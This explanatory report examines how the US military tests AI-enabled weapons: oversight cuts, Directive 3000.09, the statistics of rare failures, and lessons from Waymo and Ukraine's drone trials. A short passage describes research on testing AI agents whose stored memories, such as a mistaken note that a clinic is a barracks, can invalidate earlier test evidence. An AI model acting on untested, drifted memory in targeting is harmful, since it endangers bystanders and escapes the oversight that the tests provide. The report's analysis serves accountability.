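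The National Academies' committee agreed with the test office that any weapon needs a new operational test before the military fields a substantive update to its AI. The committee calls this a "mini-OT" and says testers could run it in a digital twin, a simulation that engineers keep closely matched to a particular real system. It expects most later versions to need less testing than earlier ones, depending on how much has changed.

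It is hard to judge how much retraining has changed an image recogniser. In conventional software, an engineer can list the edited lines and work out which functions they affect, but adding a few hundred pictures of snow to a recogniser's training may also alter its answers in sunshine. A short repeat test is easier to defend if the testers first run the recogniser on the whole collection of stored pictures, which a computer can do in hours, and use any differences from the previous version's answers to decide which outdoor trials to repeat.

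Testing is harder when software must be updated quickly. When staff retrained Maven overnight for Ukraine, they could have rerun tests on stored pictures, but not a range trial. An army at war may reasonably decide that a new version with little testing is better than an old one that cannot recognise tanks in snow. If the system only suggests where analysts should look, they can still catch many of the new version's mistakes, but a weapon that fires on its own lacks that protection.

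### What recent programmes measured

The National Academies' study found that little of this testing was routine in 2023. The Air Force had no standard, repeatable process for testing AI and integrating it into its major programmes. In the few examples that the committee knew of, including Maven, the military had added AI to existing systems outside the usual process for buying weapons. The Pentagon's test office had not yet published formal AI guidance for the whole department, and an official from the office said that the department was "not where we need to be". Nobody below the Air Force's most senior leaders had enough authority to change how the whole service tested AI. The committee examined policies and organisations, so it did not measure hits or harm to bystanders.

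Since then, the department has filled much of the gap in written guidance. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which took effect on 9 December 2024, gives procedures for operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. The department published its *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) in February 2025 and a companion on autonomous systems (Department of Defense, 2025) in September. According to slides from CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information centre, the manuals set out what the department requires and the guidebooks explain how to meet those requirements.

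Practice seems to have changed more slowly. Four of the ten officials in GAO's 2026 survey said their projects' requirements were not aligned with the department's principles for responsible AI, which include testing and real-time monitoring. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reports that 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's plan to carry out those principles were incomplete in April 2026. The division responsible had filled three of its ten posts. The survey covered a small sample, ten of more than 300 projects, but the unfinished tasks concern the whole department.

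Testers also need to know which systems contain AI. According to Porter and colleagues, the Pentagon's AI centre once asked weapons programmes that used AI to identify themselves. None did, although the centre itself had counted several hundred. CNAS calls this "hidden AI" and recommends that contracts require suppliers to disclose where they have used techniques that are hard to test. It also warns that technical measures may not reflect how a system performs in operations, so testers, operators and developers should revise the measures together. Like the National Academies, CNAS studied policy and did not run a weapons trial.

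Ukraine tested AI-guided drones from seven companies and reported the results in September 2026. The defence ministry and Brave1, a state organisation that supports military technology, gave each company the same task, according to Censor.NET's *Ministry of Defense and Brave1 tested AI-guided drones* (2026). The drone had to fly two kilometres, detect and lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away, and hit it without the pilot touching the controls. Each team had up to three attempts and needed two hits to pass. Six companies passed, and the ministry recommended their products for purchase.

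Giving all the companies the same task made their results comparable, which is better than relying on each manufacturer's own demonstrations. But three attempts are very few, and a drone that hits its target half the time would pass such a test half the time. The trial also came after the technology was in wide use. The ministry said that Ukrainian forces were using more than 70 models of AI and computer-vision systems against enemy targets, and that hits with AI guidance had increased tenfold since the start of the year.

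The published criteria count only hits on the target. They do not mention nearby people or civilian vehicles, or where drones that missed came down. A company could pass with one miss in three, and a miss apparently caused three deaths in Zaporizhzhia. The organisers could have measured some of this danger at little cost by parking an old bus near the route and failing any drone that attacked it. They could also have recorded how far each miss landed from the target.

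The ministry says that a human decides whether to use the AI, and RBC-Ukraine quotes Brave1 as saying that military units will decide this for each mission. Keeping such drones away from civilians would then depend largely on the units' judgement. The trial did not test that judgement or give the units figures on misses and wrong targets to inform it.

AI agents, a newer kind of software, raise a different problem. An agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that pursues a goal through many steps and chooses its own tools and sources. In June 2026, the Pentagon launched Agent Network, which will use agents to scan intelligence and offer commanders options, and promised that it would undergo rigorous testing. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) reviewed 240 documented test practices to see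 whether they would work on such systems.

Researchers found eight assumptions behind the established testing methods and concluded that AI agents weaken all of them. For example, testers assume that they can set limits on what a system might do, that repeated runs will give similar results, that evidence stays valid until somebody changes the system, and that testing the parts helps them understand the whole. If an agent keeps a memory, test evidence can become invalid even though nobody has changed the system. Suppose a targeting agent passes its tests and later stores a mistaken note that a clinic is a barracks. Its suggestions would then depend on a memory that nobody has tested.

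Richard and colleagues think that, if the methods mature, testing agents can support narrow claims, such as that an agent stays within a defined mission or that its results vary by a known amount from run to run. They propose giving test evidence an expiry date and making a named person or body responsible for the remaining uncertainty. Their paper reviews methods and has no results for hits or harm. It also excludes classical machine learning, so its conclusions do not apply directly to a recogniser that has stopped learning.

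### The Pentagon's independent test office

The armed services have their own test teams. The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) checks their work on behalf of the defence secretary and Congress. It sets test policy, oversees the testing of major weapons and reports on the results, and it issued the 2024 manual on testing AI. Less than six months after the manual took effect, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the office to shrink.

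Hegseth's memo of 27 May 2025 limited DOT&E to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. The office had 82 civilians and 12 military staff at the time, according to Military Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon's testing office in half, appoints new leader* (2025). It had more authorised posts than staff, but sources differ on how many. The breakdown in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) adds up to 89 civilian posts in May 2025, 30 in June 2025 and 45 in January 2026. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), which covers the same GAO report, gives a starting figure of 126. By either count, the office has regained only some of the posts it lost. The group that oversees land weapons fell from 19 posts to four, then rose to five.

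The order also ended the office's contractor support, so the office lost outside analysts as well as its own staff. IDA, which published *Trustworthy Autonomy*, received notice that all its tasks for DOT&E were over, according to CBS News' *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank after Hegseth slashes weapons-testing office*. Amy Henninger has been DOT&E's permanent director since 23 March 2026, according to the office's *The Honorable Amy E. Henninger, Ph.D*.

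Hegseth said the office performed redundant functions that the law did not require and that slowed the delivery of weapons. He put the savings at $300 million a year. He has also argued for accepting more risk when buying weapons to reduce the risk in operations. This is partly reasonable, because troops who wait years for a better system may die using an old one. But it concerns the danger to a military's own troops. Bystanders gain nothing directly from faster delivery and are exposed to any fault that a quicker test missed.

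The number of programmes DOT&E oversaw fell from 265 in the 2024 fiscal year to 173 in 2025, partly because tests were completed and programmes were cancelled or merged. In February 2026, the office was overseeing 15 of about 110 programmes in a fast-track scheme for new weapons, and its staff warned that the services could use such routes to avoid legally required tests. According to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026), GAO concluded that the cuts limit the "depth and breadth" of the office's oversight and have left some staff responsible for kinds of warfare outside their expertise. GAO found a higher risk that weapons will reach troops with undocumented shortfalls, but it did not identify a confirmed case.

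By August 2026, the Pentagon's operational testing office (DOT&E) had moved its public reports, including some that had been online for years, behind a login that requires a Defense Department identity card, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). An official said that foreign adversaries could use AI to piece together a detailed picture of American weaknesses from the reports. The concern is plausible, since a program can collect scattered details much faster than an analyst. But it is a stronger reason to remove sensitive details than to withdraw the whole collection, because the restriction also prevents the public from learning whether testers looked for harm to bystanders at all.

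## What can testing not prove?

A weapon that endangers bystanders once in every few hundred engagements can still pass every trial if there are too few trials for the failure to appear. Readers would not learn of such a failure even if the Pentagon published all its test reports.

### How many clean trials a claim needs

In the invented example of a gun beside a public road, the gun fails a trial if it would have fired with a civilian in the way. If its probability of failing a trial is p, it passes one trial with probability 1 − p, and n independent trials with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A gun with a 1 per cent chance of failing each trial has a 37 per cent chance of passing 100 in a row, so passing all 100 would be weak evidence that a gun's failure rate is below 1 per cent.

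Testers usually want a result that a bad gun would achieve no more than one time in 20, which statisticians call 95 per cent confidence. This requires (1 − p)ⁿ to be at most 0.05. For any confidence level C, the number of clean trials is

n ≥ ln(1 − C) ÷ ln(1 − p).

At 95 per cent confidence, this is roughly 3 divided by the failure rate. Each failure during the test raises the number.

| Claim at 95% confidence | Trials needed with no failures | With one failure | With two failures |
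|---|---|---|---|
| Fails less than once in 100 | 300 | 470 | 630 |
| Fails less than once in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 | 6,300 |
| Fails less than once in a million | 3 million | 4.7 million | 6.3 million |

A crew that ran one trial every ten minutes, eight hours a day, could finish 3,000 trials in about three months, but three million would take 250 years. The US military's safety standard rates a mishap as "improbable" only if its probability is below one in a million, so outdoor trials alone cannot establish that rating for a whole weapon.

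Small trials prove very little by this measure. When Ukraine compared AI-guided drones in September 2026, each company had at most three attempts. Three hits in three attempts would show with 95 per cent confidence only that a drone misses less than 63 per cent of the time.

Confidence is also easy to misread. It describes how rarely a bad gun would pass, not how likely a gun that passed is to be good. For example, if 90 of 100 designs fail on average once in 1,000 engagements and the other ten never fail, about four or five of the bad designs will get through 3,000 trials without a failure, along with the ten good ones. Nearly a third of the designs that passed would be bad.

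Engineers have known about this limit for decades. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a flight computer that is allowed to fail only once in a billion ten-hour flights. On average, testers would have to run one copy for more than 1.1 million years, or 10,000 copies for 114 years, to see one failure.

Finding and fixing faults during testing does not help enough. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, analysed test data from a command and control system. Between its 40th and 130th failures, the total testing time rose nearly twelvefold, but the estimated average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. Testers tend to find the faults that cause the most frequent failures first, so each later fault takes longer to find and fixing it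 improves reliability less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

Kalra and Paddock applied the formula to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation study. American drivers were causing 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show that driverless cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving around the clock at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years. To measure the death rate to within 20 per cent, the fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take those cars about 400 years.

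The larger figure follows from the number of deaths researchers would need to count, which is (1.96 ÷ 0.2)², or 96. The same number applies to any rare failure, so an army would have to observe about 96 failures of a gun to know its failure rate to within 20 per cent. If it didn't have time to observe them in trials, it would have to observe them in real use, where they could harm people.

Not every weapon needs an extremely low failure rate, however. Littlewood and Strigini note that military systems often have lower safety requirements than similar civilian ones, because the sophisticated technology that protects troops from an enemy is also harder to make fault-free. Ashmore (2014), of Britain's defence research laboratory, argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though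 probably not in all. He warns that those who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, recommends statistical testing but acknowledges how hard it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability that way.

Extensive testing could therefore support a claim of one failure in 1,000 engagements. Whether that rate is good enough depends partly on how often the army fires. Over 15,000 engagements, it would mean about 15 failures.

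To test the software on 3 million recorded scenes, testers would first need that many different, realistic scenes, and they would have to know the right answer in every one. Computing speed is rarely the obstacle, since a computer that takes a tenth of a second per scene could replay them all in three and a half days.

### Why 3,000 trials can be worth only 194

The formula assumes that trials are independent, but testers often repeat scenes to save effort. They might set up 100 scenes and run each one 30 times. If the gun holds fire for a cyclist at dusk, it will probably do so when the same cyclist rides past again, so the second run adds less information than a new scene would.

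Statisticians measure this similarity with a correlation, which here runs from 0 (a repeat is as informative as a new scene) to 1 (a repeat adds nothing). With m runs of each scene and a correlation of r, the number of independent trials that would carry the same information is approximately

total trials ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r).

For 30 runs of each scene and a correlation of 0.5, that gives 3,000 ÷ 15.5, or about 194. Putting 194 into the first formula gives a failure rate of about 1.5 per cent, or one in 65, which is the most the testers can claim. If the 3,000 runs had been independent, they could have claimed one in 1,000.

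The table shows how much the choice of scenes matters when the total stays at 3,000 clean trials and the correlation at 0.5.

| Scenes | Runs of each | Equivalent independent trials | Failure rate shown at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 | 3,000 | Below 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 3 | 1,500 | Below 0.2% |
| 300 | 10 | 545 | Below 0.5% |
| 100 | 30 | 194 | Below 1.5% |
| 10 | 300 | 20 | Below 14% |

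More repeats cannot make up for too few scenes. If results from repeats of the same scene have a correlation of 0.5, 100 scenes give no more information than 200 independent trials, even if testers repeat each scene a million times. When testers replay a stored picture to a recogniser that has stopped learning, the correlation is 1 because the answer is always the same, so repeats add no information.

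Testers do not know the correlation, and they cannot estimate it from a test with no failures, because the estimate depends on whether failures cluster in particular scenes. The cautious choice is to count each scene once. A hundred scenes without a failure would then support only a claim that the failure rate is below 3 per cent. Even that assumes the scenes are independent, and scenes filmed in one week on one range share the same season, buildings and mannequins.

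### When nobody knows the operational profile

A test result predicts performance in use only if the test scenes resemble those the weapon will meet and occur in similar proportions. Littlewood and Strigini note that nobody knows how to convert a program's reliability in one environment into its reliability in another. Engineers can load a bridge beyond anything it will carry and infer that ordinary traffic is safe, but software has no equivalent test because it usually fails on particular combinations of events. The National Academies' *Emerging AI Technologies and Future T&E Implications* (2023) finds that existing theory cannot reliably predict how a learned model will perform in new conditions.

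A gun might fail once in 10,000 engagements in ordinary traffic but once in 50 among crowds fleeing on foot. If crowds are present in 1 per cent of engagements, the overall failure rate is about 3 in 10,000. If war raises that share to 30 per cent, the rate rises to about 6 in 1,000, which makes the gun about 20 times more dangerous to bystanders although nothing in it has changed. Nobody could have predicted that share before the war, because it depends on which towns people flee, by which roads and in what season.

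One answer, which Herd and colleagues propose, is to keep a separate failure rate for each situation and reweight the rates as conditions change. When the crowds arrived, officers could raise their estimate of the overall failure rate from 3 in 10,000 to 6 in 1,000 without running more trials, and perhaps switch the gun off.

Measuring a separate failure rate for each situation improves on a single average, but it assumes that each rate stays roughly constant. "Crowd at night" might mean shoppers in peacetime and people carrying the wounded in war, and the gun's failure rate may differ between the two. Separate rates also need more trials. Requiring 3,000 failure-free trials for each of the roadside gun's 243 combinations of test conditions would mean 729,000 in total.

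Testers can reduce that burden by concentrating on rare, dangerous scenes and weighting the results by how often those scenes occur. To show an overall failure rate below one in 10,000 with ordinary sampling, they would need about 30,000 trials without a failure. If all the danger came from night-time crowds, which made up 1 per cent of engagements, they would only have to show a failure rate below one in 100 in those engagements, which would take 300 trials without a failure.

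Weighted sampling works well only when testers already have good evidence of where the danger lies, and they may not have it. They need to know how common night-time crowds are. If these crowds make up 10 per cent of engagements instead of 1 per cent, the same 300 trials support an overall claim of only one in 1,000. Testers must also be right that the other 99 per cent of engagements are harmless, and checking this would take about 30,000 trials.

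It is simpler to narrow the conditions of use. If the army forbids firing at night or near crowds, it no longer needs to prove anything about those situations, and 3,000 varied trials might cover what remains. The proof then depends on troops obeying the restriction, unless the equipment enforces it, as a gun mount that cannot turn towards a town would. For example, a gun might fail once in 1,000 engagements inside the permitted conditions and once in 20 outside them. If troops broke the rule in only 2 per cent of engagements, the overall failure rate would roughly double, to about two in 1,000.

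### People and places missing from the test

Tests also leave out much of what happens around a weapon in war. According to the National Academies, controlled tests give over-optimistic results, but real-world tests can endanger bystanders, as accidents with driverless cars have shown.

Tests cannot fully reproduce how frightened people move. They run, turn back for a child, crouch behind cars or lie flat, while mannequins on carts follow a track at a steady speed. Volunteers can act out some of this behaviour, but they know that nobody will shoot, and organisers have usually told them where to go. Testers could not ethically terrify a real crowd, even in front of an unloaded gun.

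Recordings of real emergencies partly fill this gap. Testers can use them to learn how people actually move and to write better instructions for volunteers. But most such recordings come from phones and street cameras, which record a scene differently from the weapon's sensors, so the recordings are more useful for designing tests than for calculating the weapon's failure rate.

A simulator can include any behaviour that its designers know about and can describe. If the same firm builds the gun and the simulator, whatever its engineers failed to imagine will be missing from both. If one real engagement in 1,000 contains something the simulator cannot produce, and the gun fails in half of those engagements, then it fails in at least one real engagement in 2,000, even if it completes three million simulated runs without a failure.

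When engineers validate a simulator against real equipment, they mainly check common scenes. To confirm that it is right about a failure that happens once in a million engagements, they would need the millions of real trials that the simulator is meant to replace.

A second simulator, built by a separate team, should catch some of the omissions, but probably fewer than one might hope. Littlewood and Strigini review experiments in which separate teams wrote programs for the same task. Using several versions improved reliability, but much less than it would have if the versions had failed independently. One reason is that some inputs are difficult for every team. Similarly, two teams that have never seen a town under bombardment may both leave smoke out of their simulators.

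Cummings (2026), in *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons*, argues that only real-world testing uncovers such hidden failures, and that testing weapons only in simulation could lead to catastrophic oversights. She recommends physical test ranges for military AI and shared evaluation methods. Tests on a range would include real light, weather and vibration, but not real civilians.

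### What driverless cars revealed on the road

Driverless cars are the best available comparison, because they use similar recognition software near the public and their operators have far more data than any weapons programme has published. By 2015, Google's test fleet had had 11 crashes in about 1.3 million miles, too few to compare its injury rate with that of human drivers. By the end of June 2026, its sister company Waymo had driven about 271 million miles without a human driver.

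That is almost exactly the distance Kalra and Paddock calculated for a claim about deaths, and their figure applies only if no deaths occur. Serious injuries are more common, so evidence about them accumulates sooner. Waymo reports 55 fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 95 per cent, which implies about three such crashes instead of about 58. Allowing for chance at 95 per cent confidence, Waymo's rate would be at most about an eighth or a seventh of the human rate.

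The numbers come from the company, but Quartz (2026) reports that the research has passed peer review. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reports that independent analyses support the claim that the cars are safer than human drivers. The evidence is still limited because, as Quartz notes, the cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) adds that researchers can calculate crash rates only for operators that publish their mileage.

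Despite this record, Waymo's cars had a dangerous fault. American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In 2025, some Waymo cars slowed or stopped for such a bus and then drove past it, though nobody was hurt. NPR reported that the school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 cases. In one, a car passed the bus moments after a student crossed in front of the car, while the student was still in the road. Atlanta's schools reported six more cases, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025).

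The cause was a conflict between two sensible rules, one to yield to stopped school buses and one to avoid blocking them. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* quotes the company's explanation that engineers had designed the software to avoid blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. While the car waited for a stopped bus, the software could classify it as being in the way and move it on. A test of whether the cameras could recognise a school bus would not have exposed this, since the car had already yielded to the bus.

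Whatever simulations and trials Waymo ran before release did not keep the fault off the road. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, filed with the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, records that monitoring of cars in service identified an incident on 22 September 2025. By then the fleet had driven more than 100 million miles, but only a tiny share of those miles involved a stopped school bus, so distance alone was a poor measure of the evidence.

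Waymo updated its cars by 17 November 2025 and recalled the old software. Further incidents occurred in Austin in January 2026, and the NTSB, the federal accident investigator, is examining them. According to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, the regulator began reviewing whether the fix had worked on 9 November 2026, because most of the violations had occurred after Waymo said the fix was complete. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

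The recall covers software released on or after 20 August 2025, but Atlanta's cases began in May, so earlier versions may have had the same fault or a similar one.

Weapons developers will find it harder to learn this way. The cars drive every day on the streets where they will keep operating, and school districts, television reporters and a regulator all helped reveal the fault. A weapon may spend years in storage and then be used near civilians for the first time in a war, with few independent witnesses. Car makers can also compare their results with a known rate of deaths per mile for human drivers, but no comparable public figure seems to exist for how often human gunners hit bystanders.

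### Enemies who adapt and software that changes

Road accidents happen largely by chance, but enemy commanders who learn that a weapon performs badly in certain situations can try to bring those situations about. The average failure rate then becomes less useful, and the rate in the worst situations matters more. In the roadside gun example, the worst-case rate is one in 50. Bystanders bear much of this risk when fighters move among civilians or use civilian vehicles.

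Porter and colleagues recommend that testers measure how quickly an opponent can find ways to exploit a system and how quickly its developers can respond. These measurements would help an army judge whether it can keep up with the opponent, but not how much danger the system poses to bystanders. Every quick response also produces a new version of the software that has had little testing.

Strictly, each new version needs its own trials. Littlewood and Strigini observe that there is no limit to how much worse a bad fix can make a program, and that running the new version for a long time without trouble seems to be the only way to become confident in a fix. At 48 trials a working day, developers who update the gun every month would complete only about 1,000 trials on each version. If the trials were independent and none failed, the developers could claim a failure rate below 0.3 per cent, but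 not one below 0.1 per cent.

Waymo's mileage has the same weakness. About 11 weeks passed between the first software release covered by the recall and the one that replaced it. At the regulator's figure of 2 million miles a week, the fleet would have driven about 22 million miles in that time, less than a tenth of the distance needed to support a claim about deaths. The long record is still relevant because one version usually resembles the next, but there is no agreed way to decide how much of it applies to a new version.

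### Can earlier evidence replace trials?

Engineers can use Bayesian statistics to count such evidence. They usually know something about a system before they test it, because they have examined the design and seen how earlier models performed. A Bayesian calculation starts with a probability that expresses what they already believe, then adjusts it as trial results arrive.

Trials alone reveal little about a program's reliability to someone with no prior belief about it. According to Littlewood and Strigini, if the program has run for a period t₀ without failing, the chance that it will run for a further period t without failing is t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours without failure, there is only an even chance of another 1,000. To conclude from the same test that the program has an even chance of running for a million hours without failing, a tester must essentially have believed that before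 the test began.

A strong prior belief greatly changes the result. In the table below, one engineer is 99 per cent sure before testing that the roadside gun fails no more than once in a million engagements, and another is 50 per cent sure. Neither has any view about how often the gun fails if the rate is higher than that, so the calculation assumes the worst failure rate consistent with the clean trials.

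| Prior belief in one in a million | Worst-case chance of failure in the next engagement, before testing | After 194 clean independent trials | After 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1 in 100 | 1 in 50,000 | 2 in a million |
| 50% | 1 in 2 | 1 in 700 | 1 in 11,000 |

With the stronger belief, 3,000 trials support a claim nearly as strong as one that would otherwise need millions. The same trials allow the sceptical engineer to claim only one failure in 11,000. The reply therefore works if the 99 per cent is justified.

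*Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) argues that engineers can rarely be certain of a safety claim and that expert judgement will remain part of any such case. That judgement could be based on a developer's track record. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that, if a method has succeeded in all n of its past uses, the chance that it will succeed next time is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2) for someone with no other information. To reach 99 per cent, a developer would need to have built 98 weapons in a row that were similar to the new one and known to fail no more than once in a million engagements. It is very unlikely that any developer has such a record.

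Engineers cannot check a recogniser by reading its code, so the prior belief depends heavily on earlier tests. Those tests have the same problems with repeated scenes and an unknown operational profile.

### Evidence from weapons in service

Monitoring after fielding avoids some of these problems, because the weapon encounters real people in the proportions found in actual use, and it can produce excellent evidence. Littlewood and Strigini report that telephone switches in the American Bell system met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year despite their complex software. Engineers knew this only because very many switches had been running for a long time. Even so, a large outage followed in January 1990.

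Collecting this evidence for a weapon exposes people to the failures being measured. An army can reduce the danger by first having the gun track and record without firing, which Herd and colleagues call shadow mode, but a peacetime record cannot show how the gun will perform in a future war.

The record also includes only the failures that someone notices. A crew can easily record that the gun fired, but may never learn that the person it hit was a farm worker, especially if the army does not hold the ground afterwards. If observers detect only one failure in ten, 3,000 engagements without a reported failure could include up to about 30 unrecorded ones. Those engagements would then support a claim that the failure rate is below 1 per cent, rather than the 0.1 per cent that full detection would support.

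## Who decides that the evidence is good enough?

Trials and service records can narrow the range of a weapon's possible failure rates, but someone still has to decide whether the remaining doubt is acceptable. In the United States, officials inside the defence department make that decision under its directive *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). No outside regulator certifies weapons the way aviation authorities certify airliners.

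### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon must go through "rigorous" verification and validation, which check that it meets its specification and that the specification suits its purpose, as well as realistic developmental and operational testing. The results must provide "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will work as expected against an enemy who adapts, stay within the time and area its commander intended, and be robust enough to keep failures rare and their effects small. These requirements apply however the military buys the weapon, and whether or not the Pentagon's independent test office oversees it.

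The directive does not put a number on sufficient confidence or set minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, though one of the department's under secretaries oversees work on such thresholds. Under the directive, minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", not avoiding all risk by never firing. One reason to leave out a number is that a gun that fires over open sea and a drone that searches for targets over a town need different limits. Without one, however, outsiders have no fixed standard against which to judge an approval.

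After the first operational test, engineers must test every further change to confirm that it has not degraded critical safety features. An "operating state" is the weapon's status, such as searching or tracking. Adding a new state requires extra tests, and changing how the weapon moves between states may require a new operational test of the whole system. These two rules suit conventional code better than a recogniser, because retraining a recogniser can change its outputs while the weapon's states stay the same. The general duty to test changes still covers retraining, and officials decide how much testing is "appropriate".

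Testers must also confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram the weapon's algorithms with new data. Quick reprogramming makes it easier to correct dangerous behaviour that appears in service.

Some autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering in the first review and the under secretary for acquisition in the second. Before development, the officials verify that the design and planned use account for "risks to non-targets". Before fielding, they verify that tests have assessed the weapon's reliability under realistic conditions, that trained crews can understand its displays, that lawyers have reviewed it, and that someone will monitor it for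 changes that could cause failures. The second review has no separate check on risks to non-targets, so the officials consider bystanders mainly through the test results and the legal review. The head of the test office is not an approver, but the office has a representative on the working group that advises the approvers.

| Example | Senior review | Testing under the directive |
|---|---|---|
| A drone that searches a town for fuel tanks and attacks them | Before development and before fielding | Required |
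| A supervised gun that defends a crewed ship or a staffed base against a sudden missile or drone attack | Exempt | Required |
| A supervised gun that defends an uncrewed vehicle and fires only at equipment | Exempt | Required |
| A jammer that selects enemy equipment by itself and causes no physical damage | Exempt | Required |
| A missile that attacks only the target its operator selected | Exempt | Required |
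| Software that recommends targets and is not part of a weapon | Outside the directive | Not required |

The hypothetical gun beside the public road would need senior review, because it fires at people and the exemption for defending a base covers only firing at equipment. A supervised gun in the same place that fired only at attacking drones would be exempt, even if its shells could land on the same road. The Maven software that produced the target list for Minab, shown in the last row, appears to fall outside the directive because it is not a weapon system.

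The exemptions may be broader than they appear. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense in 2023 that the word "defending" greatly widened the exemption, because almost any weapon on a drone in enemy territory could count as defending the drone. The outlet added that tanks are equipment but usually have people inside. The 2023 text also extended the exemption for base and ship defence to networked weapons located elsewhere. If the network fails, such a weapon may still fire with no supervisor on site. Patriot batteries, which shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, are exempt when they run automatically against heavy attacks.

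Nobody outside the department knows how often senior review has stopped or changed a weapon. In 2019, a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to undergo this review. By January 2023, the department was telling campaigners that it could not comment on specific weapons.

### Waivers and the duty to tell Congress

In cases of urgent military need, the deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review. The waiver clause covers the approvals and the checks that go with them, but not the directive's separate section on testing, so the weapon must still go through realistic tests. But the three officials who carry out the review are the people who check that those tests took place. A waiver therefore removes the main point at which missing evidence would hold up a weapon.

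Section 1061 of the U.S. defence act for fiscal year 2026, *Notification of waivers under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, requires the defence secretary to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of any waiver. The secretary must give the reason for the waiver, describe the weapon and estimate how long the waiver will last. The notice must be unclassified but may have a classified annex.

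The notice requirement closes one gap but leaves two others. The committees receive the notice up to a month after the decision, when the weapon may already be in use. They also receive no notice about weapons the department has classed as exempt, because those need no waiver. The law covers any successor to the directive, so the department cannot escape it by renaming the policy. But if a successor required fewer reviews, officials would have fewer requirements to waive and less to report.

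### The update due in September 2026

President Trump ordered a revision of the directive on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the defence secretary until 3 September to update it and required annual reviews after that. No update appears to have been published as of early December. On 16 September, Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) still described the 2023 text's requirements as current. The department may have missed the deadline or finished a revision without publishing it, so nobody outside the government can yet tell what has changed.

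The memorandum leaves it unclear what a revision would do. It calls for "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also for rigorous testing and reliable, controllable systems. It defines robustness as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions", which is a demanding standard for a recogniser. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* notes that the memorandum makes the military chain of command, rather than an external regulator, accountable for the use of AI.

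NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a defence official as saying that, under the directive, "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". The 2023 text requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it permits autonomous weapons and does not guarantee that an operator will be in the loop. A revision could therefore weaken protection without changing the wording on human judgement, for instance by widening the exemptions.

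NSPM-11 also required the director of national intelligence and the defence secretary, acting through the director of the National Security Agency, to submit standard methods for testing and evaluating national-security AI by 3 October. White House officials review the methods before any publication, and the memorandum requires publication only "where appropriate". Standard methods would make results from different programmes easier to compare, but they would help bystanders only if they included a measure such as how often a weapon endangers people near its target. The memorandum specifies no measures.

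The other item is an AI test range, which officials were to include in a plan for computing resources, subject to funding. In *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, the group's president, Brad Carson, welcomed both the range and the work on testing. The range appears in a paragraph about secure computing facilities, so it may be a place for running software rather than the kind of physical range that Cummings recommends.

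The department has also tightened one rule through a software instruction that took effect on 8 September. The instruction requires a person to review and approve any AI-generated change to a safety-critical function, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Teams must treat AI-written code as unverified and record which models and significant datasets they used to generate or test software. These records could help an investigator find out which version of a program was running when something went wrong.

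### Faster approval for counter-drone weapons

On 28 September, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, signed a memo to speed up approval of weapons and sensors that protect American forces and bases from drones. The memo changes how the ordinary safety and legal reviews work. Those reviews are among the main remaining checks on a supervised gun that defends a base, since such a gun needs no senior review.

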